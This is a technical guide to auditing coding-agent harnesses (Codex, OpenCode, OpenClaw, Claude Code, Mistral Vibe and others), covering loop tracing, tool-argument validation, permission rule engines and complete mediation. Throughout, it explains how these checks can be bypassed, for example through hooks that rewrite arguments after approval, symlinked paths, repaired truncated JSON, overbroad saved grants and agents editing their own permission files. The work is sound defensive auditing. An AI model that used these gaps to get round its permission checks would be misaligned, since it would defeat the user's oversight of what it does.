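### A real trace: Mini-SWE-Agent 2.4.5

Mini-SWE-Agent is small enough to trace completely. Barbaste and colleagues print a condensed version of its loop from release 2.4.5, and an auditor would pin the commit tagged for that release. The file names come from Rombaut, who read an earlier commit, so the auditor should check them against the pinned one.

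| Step | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | `run`, in `default.py` | Receives the task as text |
| Prompt assembly | `run` | Fills in one template for the system message and one for the task; from then on the prompt is the list of messages |
| Model call | `query` | Checks the limits, adds one to the call count and sends the whole list to the model |
| Parsing | Inside `model.query` | Returns a message that already contains the commands to run |
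| Tool lookup, validation and gate | None in the printed loop | Bash is the only tool, and each command goes straight to execution |
| Execution | `env.execute`, in `local.py` | Runs the command with Python's `subprocess.run` |
| Result handling and history | `execute_actions` | Formats the output as a message and adds it to the list |
| Stop condition and reply | `run` | Returns the result of the last step if its role is `exit` |

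The printed loop has no gate, but the program may still ask the user before running commands, because a subclass could replace `execute_actions` with a version that does. The auditor should therefore check which agent class the start-up script creates and whether that class overrides any function in the table.

The `env` object can vary too. According to the README from SWE-agent, the project behind Mini-SWE-Agent, every command runs independently, without a persistent shell session. Developers can move execution into a container by replacing `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`. The trace looks the same in both cases until the execution step, so only the configuration shows whether a command runs on the user's machine.

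The condensed version also leaves out error handling and the tracking of cost and time. The 2.4 releases added a time limit for the whole run and a cap on consecutive malformed replies. Before the cap, the loop could repeat indefinitely if the model kept sending malformed replies. A trace of a successful task would never have shown this, because every reply in it parses correctly.

### Branches that a successful trace misses

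With streaming, the response arrives in fragments. Codex uses text fragments for display and turns separate events into history items. The auditor needs to find which event causes a tool to run and what happens if the stream breaks off early. Pi does not run any tool call from a response that reached its length limit because, as Barbaste and colleagues explain, a program can repair incomplete JSON so that it passes validation with content still missing. If a call to write a file broke off halfway through the text, the repaired call could replace the whole file with half of the intended text.

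Parallel tool calls change the order of checks and actions. When a response contains two calls, the sample harness checks and runs the first before it checks the second. A parallel harness may check both and then run them together, so the first action can change something that the second check relied on. Harnesses limit this in different ways:

- Claude Code's March 2026 source runs a tool in parallel only if the tool's definition declares this safe.
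- OpenHands locks the files or terminal that a tool uses, and by default runs only one tool at a time anyway.
- Gemini CLI always runs file edits one after another. It also adds an argument called `wait_for_previous` to every tool, so the model can influence the order of the others.

The auditor should record which calls can overlap and whether refusing one call stops the rest.

A retry can repeat a model call, a tool call or a larger part of the turn. Repeating a model call mainly costs money, but repeating a tool call might send the same email twice. OpenClaw can retry after it shortens the history. It first clears its temporary buffers and tool summaries to avoid duplicate output, but the auditor still has to check whether any tool runs again. If a retry falls back to a model from a different provider, the response may also go through parsing code that the first trace never reached. Nous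 Research's *Agent Loop Internals* lists fallback models for failed calls in Hermes, along with three ways Hermes communicates with model providers.

Context compaction replaces a long history with a shorter one. Early versions of Codex asked the model for a summary and used the resulting assistant message as the new input. Text from a web page could therefore return as the assistant's own words, and the trace should still record the outside influence. Codex now uses an OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item, which the auditor can't read. This is a good reason to store permissions outside the history, as the design in *Authority Is Not a String* does, so that compaction can't remove or alter them.

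A resumed session starts from saved data that can contain unfinished work. OpenCode stores pending sub-agents and compactions as parts of messages, and its loop takes one from the saved log on each pass, so after a restart it continues with whatever is left. The auditor should find out who can write to the log, because an extra entry could start a task that no user requested. The log may also come from a session with different permission settings, so the trace should show which settings apply after the restart.

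Sub-agents may handle approvals differently from the main loop. In Claude Code's March source, a sub-agent that works for a coordinating agent shows no permission dialogs, so the auditor has to find out what happens to a call that would normally need approval. A Codex sub-agent can start with the parent's full history or only its last few turns, either of which may contain untrusted text. The sub-agent's answer then enters the parent's history, and the auditor should treat it as untrusted even though it comes from inside the harness.

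Some turns begin without a user. Pirch and colleagues list webhooks (automatic requests from other services), scheduled jobs and regular "heartbeat" signals as triggers. In the sample harness, `on_schedule` uses the same `run_turn` as the terminal, but nobody is present to answer if `check_permission` needs approval. The reply also leaves by email. Because `send_email` is outside `run_tool`, text from a private file could leave the machine without passing through `check_permission`. If the developers want `check_permission` to cover outgoing email, they can send the reply through a tool call that it examines.

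Other programs can start turns too. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes the interface that the Codex extension for VS Code uses, and recommends a separate software development kit for automated jobs. The auditor looks for where each entry point joins the path already traced, because only checks after that point can protect every entry point. OpenClaw's *Agent Loop* (2026), an early version of the project's documentation, places the network entry in `src/gateway/server-methods/agent.ts` and the command-line entry in `src/commands/agent.ts`. An auditor of that version would compare the two files before treating them as equivalent.

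A turn may not contain a model call. An OpenClaw plugin can claim a turn just before the model would be called and supply its own reply. Any check that runs only on model responses would miss that reply.

### Choosing a second and third trace

Tracing every combination of these branches would take far too long, so the auditor can go back over the first trace and mark each condition that could have gone the other way and each function that other code also calls. The second trace should cover as many of the marked places as possible, starting with those that lead to an action. Because the auditor is reading the code, they can assume that a condition is true without making the program take that branch.

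The second trace should usually contain an action that changes something. In OpenClaw, for example, a request to read and summarise a file would never reach the code that checks and executes commands on the user's machine. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how the code in `handlers/tools.ts` intercepts the model's tool calls. That code handles file reads and web requests in the same process, but forwards commands for the user's machine to a separate program, where `src/node-host/invoke.ts` compares each command with a list of permitted ones, looks up any approval, and executes the command.

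The operating mode can hide code in the same way. SuperCoder has three modes, and it can write files or run shell commands only in Coding mode. An auditor should choose a mode that permits the action under study.

For many harnesses, a good second request to trace is "Update these two files and run the tests", sent during a long interactive session. The auditor can assume that the model requests both edits at once, the test command needs approval, a sub-agent runs the tests, the history becomes long enough for compaction, and the response arrives as a stream, as it would in normal use.

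The third trace can start from a scheduled job that resumes a saved session containing an unfinished tool call. The auditor assumes that the first model request fails, so the harness retries it or switches models, and that the next tool call needs approval when no user is present. This trace covers most of the remaining branches. If the harness has no scheduler, the trace can start from an automated run through the harness's SDK instead.

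Sometimes these assumptions conflict. For example, a harness might block scheduled jobs from starting sub-agents, or run compaction only between turns. The auditor should then trace the affected branch separately, from the condition that selects it to the point where it rejoins a known path or ends.

A short run of the program can confirm the order of the steps. Anthropic's agent SDK, for example, produces messages whose types identify the stages of the loop, including compaction. If a message appears where the written trace has no step, the auditor has missed something. A step in the trace with no matching message is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a step may run without producing a message.

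The auditor can move on to the next checks once the three traces account for every place in the code that starts a process, writes a file or opens a network connection. The text search from the preparation stage lists these places. Each one should appear on a trace, or the auditor should note why the audited configuration can't reach it. For any place that remains, the auditor should trace backwards from the action through its callers to an entry point.

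## Checking how tool arguments are validated

In the sample harness, `run_tool` calls `validate` just before the permission check. The schemas that `validate` uses also go into the prompt, where they help the model write usable calls but cannot block bad ones. Only code that compares the arguments with the schema can reject a bad call. A harness can run for months without this code before anyone notices, because models usually follow the schemas in the prompt.

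### Finding the check

The auditor reads the code from where a tool call arrives to the tool's own function, looking for a call to a validation library or hand-written checks of the arguments. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code uses Zod schemas and OpenCode uses Effect schemas, both from TypeScript libraries that can check values at run time. Gemini CLI's scheduler moves each call through a state named `Validating`. After finding names like these, the auditor still has to confirm that the code checks the arguments, since a program can use a schema library just to generate descriptions for the prompt.

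A unit test can quickly show whether the harness enforces a tool's schema. The test replaces the tool with a stand-in that records whether it ran, then submits three calls: one without a required argument, one with an argument of the wrong type, and one with an argument that the schema forbids. If the stand-in runs for any of these calls, the harness doesn't enforce the rule that call breaks.

Some model providers can force the model's output to fit a schema as the model generates it, which makes malformed calls rarer. This happens on the provider's servers, so a harness that switches to another provider after an error may lose this protection. The harness still needs to validate tool arguments itself.

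The schema in the prompt may also differ from the one the tool's author wrote. Gemini CLI adds a `wait_for_previous` argument to every tool, so the auditor should find where the harness removes it again. When the definitions of MCP and plugin tools would fill more than a tenth of the model's context window, Hermes replaces them with three general tools for searching for, describing and calling the original tools. The calling tool's schema can't describe the arguments of every tool it can call, so the harness also needs to check those arguments against the inner tool's schema. Pi's *Extensions* documents such a check, in which a call from one tool to another goes through the same argument validation as a call from the model.

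### What a schema can express

Most harnesses describe arguments in JSON Schema, a standard format for stating what a piece of JSON may contain. This is the schema for the sample harness's `read_file` tool:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "max_lines": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 2000}
  },
  "required": ["path"],
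  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An argument listed under `properties` is optional unless it is also listed under `required`. Without the last line, the schema would also accept undeclared arguments.

A schema can check arguments only in isolation, without reference to the file system, the user or the current time. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 specification, includes two examples of problems a schema can't detect: a departure date in the past, and a shopping basket that the caller may not be entitled to use.

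| Argument | What a schema can check | What other code must check |
|---|---|---|
| `path` | It is a non-empty string | The file is inside the project |
| `command` | It is a string | The user permits what the command does |
| `departure_date` | It looks like a date | The date is in the future |
| `basket_id` | It is a string of the right form | This caller may use this basket |
| `old_text` | It is a non-empty string | The file still contains this text |

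A harness may not check the format of a date argument, even when the tool's schema specifies one. JSON Schema 2020-12, the version that MCP uses, treats the `format` keyword as an annotation rather than a validation rule by default, so the auditor should check whether the harness has turned format checking on.

### Coercion and repair

Models sometimes write `"42"` where the schema requires the number 42. Hermes converts such values because its developers saw open models make this mistake. The conversion is usually harmless for numbers, but booleans are riskier. In Python, `bool("false")` is `True` because every non-empty string counts as true. A harness that converts an `overwrite` argument this way could replace a file even though the model sent `"false"`. The code should convert only the exact strings `"true"` and `"false"`, and do so before validation so that every later check runs on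 the value the tool will receive.

Some harnesses also repair malformed JSON, which can hide missing content, for example when a response was truncated. Pi refuses to run tool calls from truncated responses. The auditor should look for a repair step near the parser and check whether the code confirms that the response was complete before repairing the JSON.

If the arguments contain `path` twice, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. A harness whose gate and tool parse the text in different programs could therefore check one path and open the other. The harness should parse the text once, pass the parsed values to both, and reject duplicate keys.

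Repair can also happen inside a tool. When Gemini CLI's edit tool can't find the text to replace, it uses a model to correct both the old and new text. The auditor should check whether the corrected edit goes back through validation and approval, since the user may have approved something different. In OpenCode, the edit arguments alone may not show which lines will change, because the tool tries nine ways of locating the old text, some of them approximate. Pi computes a preview of the actual change before its edit tool runs, which is more useful for the user to review than the arguments.

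### Extra fields and defaults

A harness can reject an undeclared field, drop it or pass it to the tool. Dropping it can be unsafe. For example, if the model calls `delete_file` with `dry_run` set to true and the tool has no such option, a harness that drops the field will delete the file.

Passing an extra field on to the tool can be worse. The sample harness calls each tool with `**call.args`, which turns every field into a Python parameter. Suppose `delete_file` has an internal parameter that the clean-up routine uses to skip a check. If the schema allows extra fields, the model can set that parameter too. Setting `additionalProperties` to false fixes both problems. Moving the internal parameter into a separate function also protects the tool if somebody later loosens the schema.

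The replies a harness accepts from hooks deserve the same scrutiny. *Hooks*, part of the Mistral Vibe documentation, explains that Vibe accepts unknown fields in a hook's reply and treats a missing `decision` field as "allow". A hook whose author misspelled `decision` would therefore allow the calls it was meant to refuse.

The auditor also needs to know what happens when an optional argument is absent. A search tool that defaults to the project folder is fine, but one that defaults to the user's home folder gives the model wider access when it omits the path. The default may also go unchecked, because code such as `if "path" in args: check_path(args["path"])` does nothing when the path is absent, and the tool fills in its default later. JSON Schema's `default` keyword doesn't fix this, because it is only an annotation and many validators never insert the value. The harness should fill in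 defaults itself before it validates the call. Sometimes the developers can remove the risky option. For example, Mistral Vibe's `write_file` can only create new files, so no default can make it overwrite one.

### Who must validate MCP calls

With MCP, the harness is the client and a separate server runs the tool. Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the specification, required servers to validate all tool inputs, and the current version still does. For clients, the specification only recommends showing the inputs to the user before calling the server, partly to prevent data leaks, and validating the results before passing them to the model. A harness that forwards arguments without validating them may therefore comply with the protocol.

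Whether that is acceptable depends on the assumed attacker. The server's developers write the schema, so checking arguments against it mainly protects the server from the model's mistakes. It does little to protect the user from a malicious server, which can supply the schema `{"type": "object"}` and accept any arguments the model sends. The harness needs its own rules to limit what may leave the user's machine.

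GitHub also leaves part of the validation to the developer. Its documentation recommends the `onPreToolUse` hook for validating the arguments of individual calls, and the `skipPermission` option only for trusted tools whose inputs the application already constrains. If a harness sets that option, the auditor should find the code that constrains the inputs.

The schema itself is also untrusted input. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets several rules for handling it:

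- A schema can refer to another schema at a network address. The client must not fetch that address automatically, and it should reject a schema it can't resolve instead of treating it as one that accepts everything.
- The client must support JSON Schema 2020-12 and return an error if a schema uses a version it doesn't support.
- Schemas that combine many alternatives can take a long time to check, so the client should limit their depth, their number of parts or the time it spends on them.

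The most likely defect is a `try` block around the code that loads a tool's schema. If loading fails, the harness stores no validator for that tool, and later calls to it skip validation. The harness should instead leave the tool out of its tool list.

An outdated validator can fail more quietly, by accepting calls that the schema's author expected it to reject. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the July 2026 change lets tool schemas use any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12. A validator written for the older draft-07 ignores keywords it doesn't recognise, including `unevaluatedProperties`, which newer schemas can use to forbid extra fields.

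The harness may also check a call against the wrong schema if it stores schemas by tool name alone. MCP tool names are only expected to be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Adding a prefix for each server fixes this, but the prefix should come from the user's configuration, since two servers can also report the same server name.

Servers may also attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads data. The specification says clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Pi doesn't verify them, but its documentation includes an example extension that uses them to decide when to ask the user. The extension assumes cautious values for missing hints, so it asks the user about any tool that has none. A server that falsely labels its tool as read-only may avoid the question, so the extension is suitable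 only for servers the user trusts.

### Results

If an MCP tool declares an output schema, the server must return structured results that match it, and the client should check that they do. Many audits examine only how arguments are validated and miss this check on results. The check catches type errors, such as text in a field that should hold a number, but a matching result can still contain a prompt injection in a string field.

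A harness may send the same tool result to the model and to scripts in different forms. In Pi, the model receives a tool's `content`, while scripts that call the tool receive its `structuredContent`, so a check on one doesn't cover the other. If an extension redacts a secret only from `content`, Pi drops `structuredContent` so that scripts don't receive the secret.

Results can also contain links to files, which the client may open. A link's path comes from the server, so the harness should check it as it would a path from the model.

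### Arguments that change after the check

Even a correct check is useless if the arguments change afterwards. The auditor should list, in order, every piece of code that reads or changes the arguments between parsing and execution. Suppose the sample harness's developers add hooks to `run_tool`:

```python
validate(call.args, SCHEMAS[call.name])
check_permission(call)
for hook in HOOKS:
    call.args = hook(call.name, call.args)
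output = TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
```

For example, a hook might expand a shortened path. Because the hooks run last, neither `validate` nor `check_permission` checks the arguments the tool receives. Moving the hook loop above `validate` fixes this.

Mistral Vibe uses the safer order. Its `pre_tool` hooks run before the permission prompt and can replace the model's arguments. Vibe validates the new arguments against the tool's schema and refuses the call if they don't fit. The user then sees the rewritten arguments, and the tool runs with them. An auditor of the July 2026 release should search for `before_tool` instead, the name Barbaste and colleagues found for these hooks in that version.

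Vibe also writes the new arguments into the conversation history, so the history may not show what the model originally requested. An auditor who needs the original request has to capture it in the first hook.

The order of the hooks also matters because each Vibe hook can change what the previous one produced. Hooks from the user's plugins run after the hooks in the user's settings file, so a plugin could change a path that the user's hook had just approved. The permission prompt would show the change, but there is no prompt for tools the user has set to run without asking. A hook that enforces a limit should run after every hook that rewrites arguments.

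If a Vibe hook crashes or times out, Vibe by default shows a warning and continues. If the hook was meant to narrow the tool's arguments, the tool runs with the original, wider ones. With `strict = true`, Vibe refuses the call instead. Docker's agent blocks the call by default when a comparable hook fails.

In Pi, extensions receive the arguments as an object that they can change in place. They run in the order Pi loaded them, and any of them can block the call. An extension that asks the user for permission may therefore approve arguments that a later extension changes. The auditor should check the load order and whether Pi validates the arguments again after the last extension runs. Pi's example extension for hints includes only the tool's name in its question to the user, so the user can't notice a changed argument.

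OpenClaw's hooks can also rewrite arguments. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* lists an optional field, `derivedPaths`, that a hook can receive alongside the arguments. The auditor should check that when one hook changes a path, OpenClaw updates this field before the next hook relies on it.

In a more robust design, the harness makes a private copy of the arguments after the last rewrite, validates the copy, and gives that same copy to the gate, the approval screen and the tool. No extension should be able to change the copy.

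### A path that passes the schema

Suppose that, according to the sample harness's documentation, `read_file` reads only files inside the project folder, `/work/app`. The model calls it with the path `notes/latest.md`. The path looks harmless, and it passes the schema because it is a non-empty string. However, `latest.md` is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file, in this case one in the user's home folder. Git can store symbolic links, so the link may have come with the repository.

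The developers anticipated paths that lead outside the project and wrote this check:

```python
def inside_project(path):
    return os.path.abspath(path).startswith("/work/app")
```

The function has two defects. `abspath` tidies the text of a path, including any `..`, but doesn't follow links, so it reports that `latest.md` is inside the project. The comparison also works on characters instead of folders, so it accepts a neighbouring folder called `/work/app-old`. The repair resolves the path fully, compares whole folder names, and opens the resolved path:

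```python
PROJECT = Path("/work/app").resolve(strict=True)

def resolve_in_project(path):
    target = (PROJECT / path).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(PROJECT):
        raise PermissionError("Path is outside the project")
    return target

def read_file(path, max_lines=200):
    with open(resolve_in_project(path)) as file:
        return "".join(islice(file, max_lines))
```

`read_file` should open the path that `resolve_in_project` returns. If it opened the original string, the operating system would interpret that string again, perhaps from a different working directory. For the same reason, any code that expands `~`, decodes a web address or trims spaces should run before the check, and the auditor should look for any that runs after it.

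A small gap remains between resolving the path and opening the file. If another process replaces a folder with a symbolic link at that moment, `open` follows the link. On Linux, `openat2` can close this gap, because its `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option makes the kernel refuse any path that leads outside a given folder. The gap matters most in a harness that lets untrusted code change the project but not read the rest of the disk. If the model can already run any command without a sandbox, the gap gives it no extra access.

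### The workspace guard and the content hash

The repair above protects only `read_file`, and the developers would have to remember to add it to every other tool that takes a path. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* puts the check in a shared workspace guard, which resolves paths, including symbolic links, before an action can read or change the project. An auditor can review one guard more easily than a separate check in each tool, but still has to confirm that every tool uses it.

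That harness's read-before-write check, which the sample harness lacks, requires the agent to have read a file before overwriting it. The check also uses a hash of the file's contents to detect outside changes. If the user edits the file after the agent reads it, the hash no longer matches, and the harness can stop the agent from overwriting the user's work. This protects against outdated arguments, which can be valid and refer to a file inside the project. It offers little protection against an attacker, who could have the agent read the file first.

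If a tool's instructions to the model describe a check, the auditor should look for the code that performs it. The instructions for OpenCode's edit tool include a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code in the tool that tracks which files the model has read.

Shell commands are the hardest arguments to validate. The study's harness applies the read-before-write check in its dedicated file tools, but a command run through its `bash` tool can presumably overwrite a file that the agent has never read. A guard that examines only a `path` argument won't find a path inside the command's text. OpenCode parses shell commands and resolves the paths in file-handling commands, then by default asks the user about any path outside the project. This check is worth having because it catches ordinary mistakes, but a script can open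 files that aren't named in the command, and only a sandbox can restrict that access.

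## Checking that every action passes its permission check

Complete mediation means that every path to an action passes through its permission check. The three traces can show this only for the paths they follow. To check the remaining paths, the auditor starts from the functions that carry out actions and works backwards through their callers.

### The call-site audit

The text search from the preparation stage finds most of the functions that carry out actions. The auditor lists these and adds any the search missed, such as functions that delete files or send messages. The list should also include functions that change what the agent is allowed to do later, such as those that save an "always allow" grant, switch the permission mode or load a plugin. If the audit covers leaks of private data, the list should include functions that read files too.

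The next step is to find every call site of each function. A code editor's "find references" command works better than a text search for the function's name followed by a bracket. In the sample harness, the text search would find no caller for `delete_file`, because `run_tool` looks the function up in the `TOOLS` table. The auditor has to find where the code adds the function to the table and then where it reads the table. Callbacks and event handlers hide callers in the same way. Some processes, such as many hooks and MCP servers, start from a command in a settings file, and their call site is the code that reads the setting.

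The auditor traces the callers of each call site upwards until reaching a permission check or an entry point. A call site passes the audit only if every chain of callers leading to it goes through the permission check. In the sample harness, the search finds seven call sites where the model's output can influence an action.

| Function containing the call | Effect | Route | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
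| `write_file` | Writes a file | `run_tool` | `check_permission` |
| `edit_file` | Writes a file | `run_tool` | `check_permission` |
| `delete_file` | Deletes a file | `run_tool` | `check_permission` |
| `run_command` | Starts a process | `run_tool` | `check_permission` |
| `update_issue` | Sends a request to the issue tracker's MCP server | `run_tool` | `check_permission` |
| `clean_up` | Deletes files the model marked as temporary | User cancels a task | None |
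| `on_schedule` | Emails the model's reply | Timer | None |

Five of the seven call sites go through the permission check, but the deletion in `clean_up` and the email in `on_schedule` skip it. Both came up in earlier worked examples, and the call-site list includes them regardless of which turns the auditor traced.

The harness also saves its history, contacts the model provider and starts the user's MCP server without a permission check. These exemptions are reasonable because the model doesn't choose the history file, the provider's address or the command that starts the server. The auditor should still record each exemption and its reason, because a later change could make the reason false, for example by letting the model choose the history file.

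The developers could add a check to `clean_up` and another to `on_schedule`, but whoever writes the eighth call site might forget to add one there. A more durable repair puts the check and the action in one function:

```python
def perform(name, args, origin):
    check_permission(name, args, origin)   # raises an error unless it allows the action
    return EFFECTS[name](**args)
```

`run_tool`, `clean_up` and `on_schedule` would all call `perform`, and no other code would use the functions in `EFFECTS`. The harness itself sets `origin` to a value such as "user turn" or "schedule", so the gate can refuse an email from a scheduled job even if it would ask the user about the same email in an interactive session.

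An auditor can then write an automated test that fails whenever other code refers to one of those functions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which turns 30 design decisions into testable rules, recommends much the same approach to an "unlisted path", with one test for each entry in the tool registry or the parsed source code.

The auditor can check the list of actions with a test run. On a disposable machine, the auditor replaces `check_permission` with a version that refuses everything, then runs every tool, command and scheduled job. Any listed action that still happens can run without the permission check's approval.

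### What separate checks cost OpenClaw

Many of OpenClaw's checks are at individual call sites. Suwansathit and colleagues classified the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 according to the component where the vulnerable operation takes place.

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other components | 121 | 25.7% |
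| Adapters for messaging platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
| Policy engine for shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The main finding about OpenClaw is that trust checks were written separately for each component, and often for each call site. The clearest example is its 15 messaging adapters, each with its own code for deciding who may send the agent messages. Several developers independently made the mistake of comparing a sender's display name or username, which can change, with the list of permitted senders. The fix was to compare only the fixed account identifier. For Telegram, an existing test required a username match to succeed, so the tests passed despite the defect.

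In the gateway, the problem was that callers could change the approval rules through the same route as ordinary commands, so anyone who could run a command there could also rewrite the rules. The developers removed the rule-changing methods from that route. The auditor's list should therefore include functions that alter permissions.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend checking requests where they cross from one component to another, and attaching each request's origin for the check to use. The `origin` argument in `perform` is a small example of this. The evidence for their diagnosis is good, but the counts don't measure how much a central gate would have helped. They include only flaws that people looked for and found, and 15 adapters offer many places to look. The study also doesn't include a comparable harness with a central gate. A mistake in a central gate affects every action, which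 is a good reason to keep the gate short enough to read in full.

### Reading the rule engine

Many permission checks are rule engines, which compare an action with a list of patterns and return "allow", "ask" or "deny". The auditor needs to know what the engine returns when no rule matches, and which rule takes precedence when several match.

The documented default can be misleading. OpenCode's *Permissions* gives "ask" as the result when no rule matches, but every agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows every action on every resource, so the engine never reaches that default. Barbaste and colleagues, who read the code in July 2026, described the engine of OpenCode's version 2 as denying by default. The developers may have changed it, or the study may have described the engine without its base policy. Either way, the auditor should test an action that no user-written rule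 mentions, such as access to a file outside the project. In July, the default for such access was "ask", but the version 2 documentation lists it as allowed.

Codex uses rules to control which commands may run outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule's `decision` field defaults to "allow", so a developer who forgets to set it lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

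Precedence varies more than users probably expect. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, the engine checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow before ask, so an ask rule can't override a matching allow rule. OpenCode uses the last matching rule in the list, and Codex uses the strictest match. Suppose the agent wants to run `git push`, and the user has written one of these two rule lists:

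| How the engine chooses | Deny `git push`, then allow all `git` commands | Allow all `git` commands, then ask about `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| First match in the list | Denies | Allows |
| Last match in the list (OpenCode) | Allows | Asks |
| Deny, ask, allow (Claude Code) | Denies | Asks |
| Deny, allow, ask (Docker) | Denies | Allows |
| Strictest match (Codex) | Denies | Asks |

Permission engines that give priority to denials are harder to loosen by accident, but they make exceptions awkward. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that specificity doesn't change the order of Claude Code's rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. OpenCode's engine handles exceptions easily because later rules override earlier ones, but the auditor has to find out who can add the last rule. OpenCode places an agent's own rules after the shared ones, so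 an allow rule in an agent's definition can reverse a shared deny rule. For prohibitions that must hold, OpenCode has separate policies, which run after the rules and saved approvals and can only deny.

One action may also involve several resources, such as a patch that changes three files. OpenCode chooses the last matching rule for each file and then applies the strictest of the three results. The auditor should test a patch that changes both a permitted file and a forbidden one.

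Mistral Vibe combines a general setting for each tool with lists of exceptions. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, a user's list of forbidden commands replaces the built-in list, so adding one command can remove all the default prohibitions. The same document states that Vibe normally asks before it opens an `.env` file, which often contains passwords, but doesn't ask if the file's path is on the tool's list of allowed paths. According to Mistral's *Agents*, the `safety` field in an agent's definition changes the colour of a label and doesn't affect permissions, except that Vibe hides agents marked "yolo" when an administrator has disabled automatic approval.

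The rule engine is usually only one of several layers, alongside permission modes, hooks, classifiers and the user's answers. Joshi argues that the harness should decide refusals before it consults the other layers, and that no later layer should turn a refusal into permission. To test this, the auditor combines every kind of rule with every mode and every possible hook answer, and checks that the strictest refusal always takes effect. Joshi's own harness failed the requirement to decide refusals first. Joshi reported that it met 11 of 30 checklist items and failed 14, with 5 untested. Nobody else scored it, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate such failures.

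The most permissive mode deserves particular attention. Hermes blocks a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned off all approval. It reads the approval setting only once, at start-up, so a malicious skill can't switch approval off during a session. In Vibe, an auditor would check whether forbidden commands are still blocked when the `auto-approve` agent is active.

The three designs differ in more than their rule syntax:

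| | OpenCode, version 2 | Codex | Mistral Vibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user-written rule applies | Allows most actions | Sandbox and approval settings apply to the command | Default agent allows file edits and asks about most shell commands |
| Rules conflict | Last match wins | Strictest match wins | Lists of commands and paths make exceptions to a tool's setting |
| "Always allow" | Saves a pattern for the project | Saves a command prefix for the user | Allows for the session or permanently |
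| Sub-agents | Custom ones have their own permissions | Inherit the parent's sandbox and command rules | Never have broader permissions than the parent |
| Operating-system sandbox | None in the July source | Linux, macOS and Windows | None in the July source |

Codex has the strongest design of the three for a user who expects hostile input, mainly because a mistake in its rules doesn't necessarily expose the whole machine. OpenCode's defaults suit someone who already runs the agent in an isolated environment. Vibe's design is reasonable for supervised work, but it relies heavily on the user's answers to permission prompts and on its lists being correct.

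### Saved grants

When a user clicks "always allow", the harness writes a new rule. The auditor should find out how much the rule covers, how long it lasts and who else could have written it.

A user's approval may cover one exact command, every command with the same beginning, or a whole tool. OpenCode lets each tool propose the pattern that an approval will cover. If a user approves `git status --short`, the saved rule may cover every `git status` command, and some tools propose a pattern that matches everything. In the July source, OpenCode used a table of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, to decide how many words of a command to keep in the pattern. Each entry affects how much an approval covers, so the table belongs in the audit.

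A lasting grant in Codex is an allow rule, which lets matching commands run outside the sandbox. Codex saves these rules in the user's home folder, so a grant made in one project also applies in others. Joshi would have a lasting grant let a command run outside the sandbox only if it is byte-for-byte identical to the one approved. This would produce more prompts, but it would prevent approval of a harmless-looking prefix from covering a harmful command. In Claude Code, approval of a shell command is permanent for that command in that project folder, while approval of file edits ends with the session.

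The agent should not be able to change the file that holds its permission grants. Joshi's test is to try to write to the file with every file tool and from a sandboxed shell, in every mode, and confirm that every attempt fails. Codex's sandbox makes `.codex` folders read-only even inside folders where the agent may write. Commands that run outside the sandbox don't have this restriction, so approving a general-purpose program there may also let the agent edit its own rules. The auditor should also check settings commands and network interfaces, since they may change the same file.

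A repository can bring its own rules. Codex loads a project's rules only after the user has trusted the project. Vibe does the same for the current folder, but it doesn't ask about trust before loading configuration from folders added with `--add-dir`. Vibe remembers trusted folders, and Mistral advises users to review a project's configuration again whenever it changes, which suggests that a folder stays trusted after someone edits its settings. A harness can store a hash of the trusted files and ask again when the hash changes, but the hash must also cover any scripts those files start.

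Revoking a grant may not take effect immediately. Codex reads its rule files at start-up, and Vibe applies changes to trusted folders the next time it starts. The auditor should revoke a grant during a session and check whether the harness still allows the actions it covered.

### Why the text of a command is weak evidence

Permission rules for shell commands usually match the command's text. OpenClaw's policy engine did this, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large group of its advisories to the assumption that the text is enough to identify what a command will do. A shell interprets the text before it runs anything, some programs act as many different programs depending on their arguments, and others accept shortened option names. If the permission check interprets any of this differently from the shell or the program, it approves one action and a different one runs. *Coding-Agenten*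 (Cornelißen, 2026) describes October 2026 advisories for several coding agents that shared the general flaw of approving something other than what ran.

Adding more forbidden patterns fixes only the cases someone has already found. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend an engine that interprets a command as the shell would and rejects anything it can't analyse. Where possible, a simpler fix is for the harness to start the program directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell interprets the text. The harness still has to interpret the program's own options.

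Joshi distinguishes between approving and refusing commands. To approve a command automatically, the gate must parse every character exactly as the shell will, but to refuse one, it should match anything that might be dangerous, even if some matches are false alarms. A single parser can't do both jobs well. Claude Code's rules reflect this difference when a command begins by setting environment variables. Deny and ask rules match the rest of the command whatever those variables are, while allow rules do so only for certain variables known to be safe.

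Codex splits a script into separate commands only when it consists of plain words and simple connecting operators, and then applies the strictest result to the whole script. It treats a script with anything more complicated, such as a variable or a redirection, as one call to the shell. This works well for allow rules, because a rule that permits `git add` won't match a complicated script that contains it. But a rule that forbids a command won't match it inside such a script either, so the auditor should check what the approval settings and the sandbox do with scripts that Codex doesn't split.

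Even a perfect parser can't determine what a program will do. For example, a permitted test command runs whatever is in the project's test files, which the agent may have just edited.

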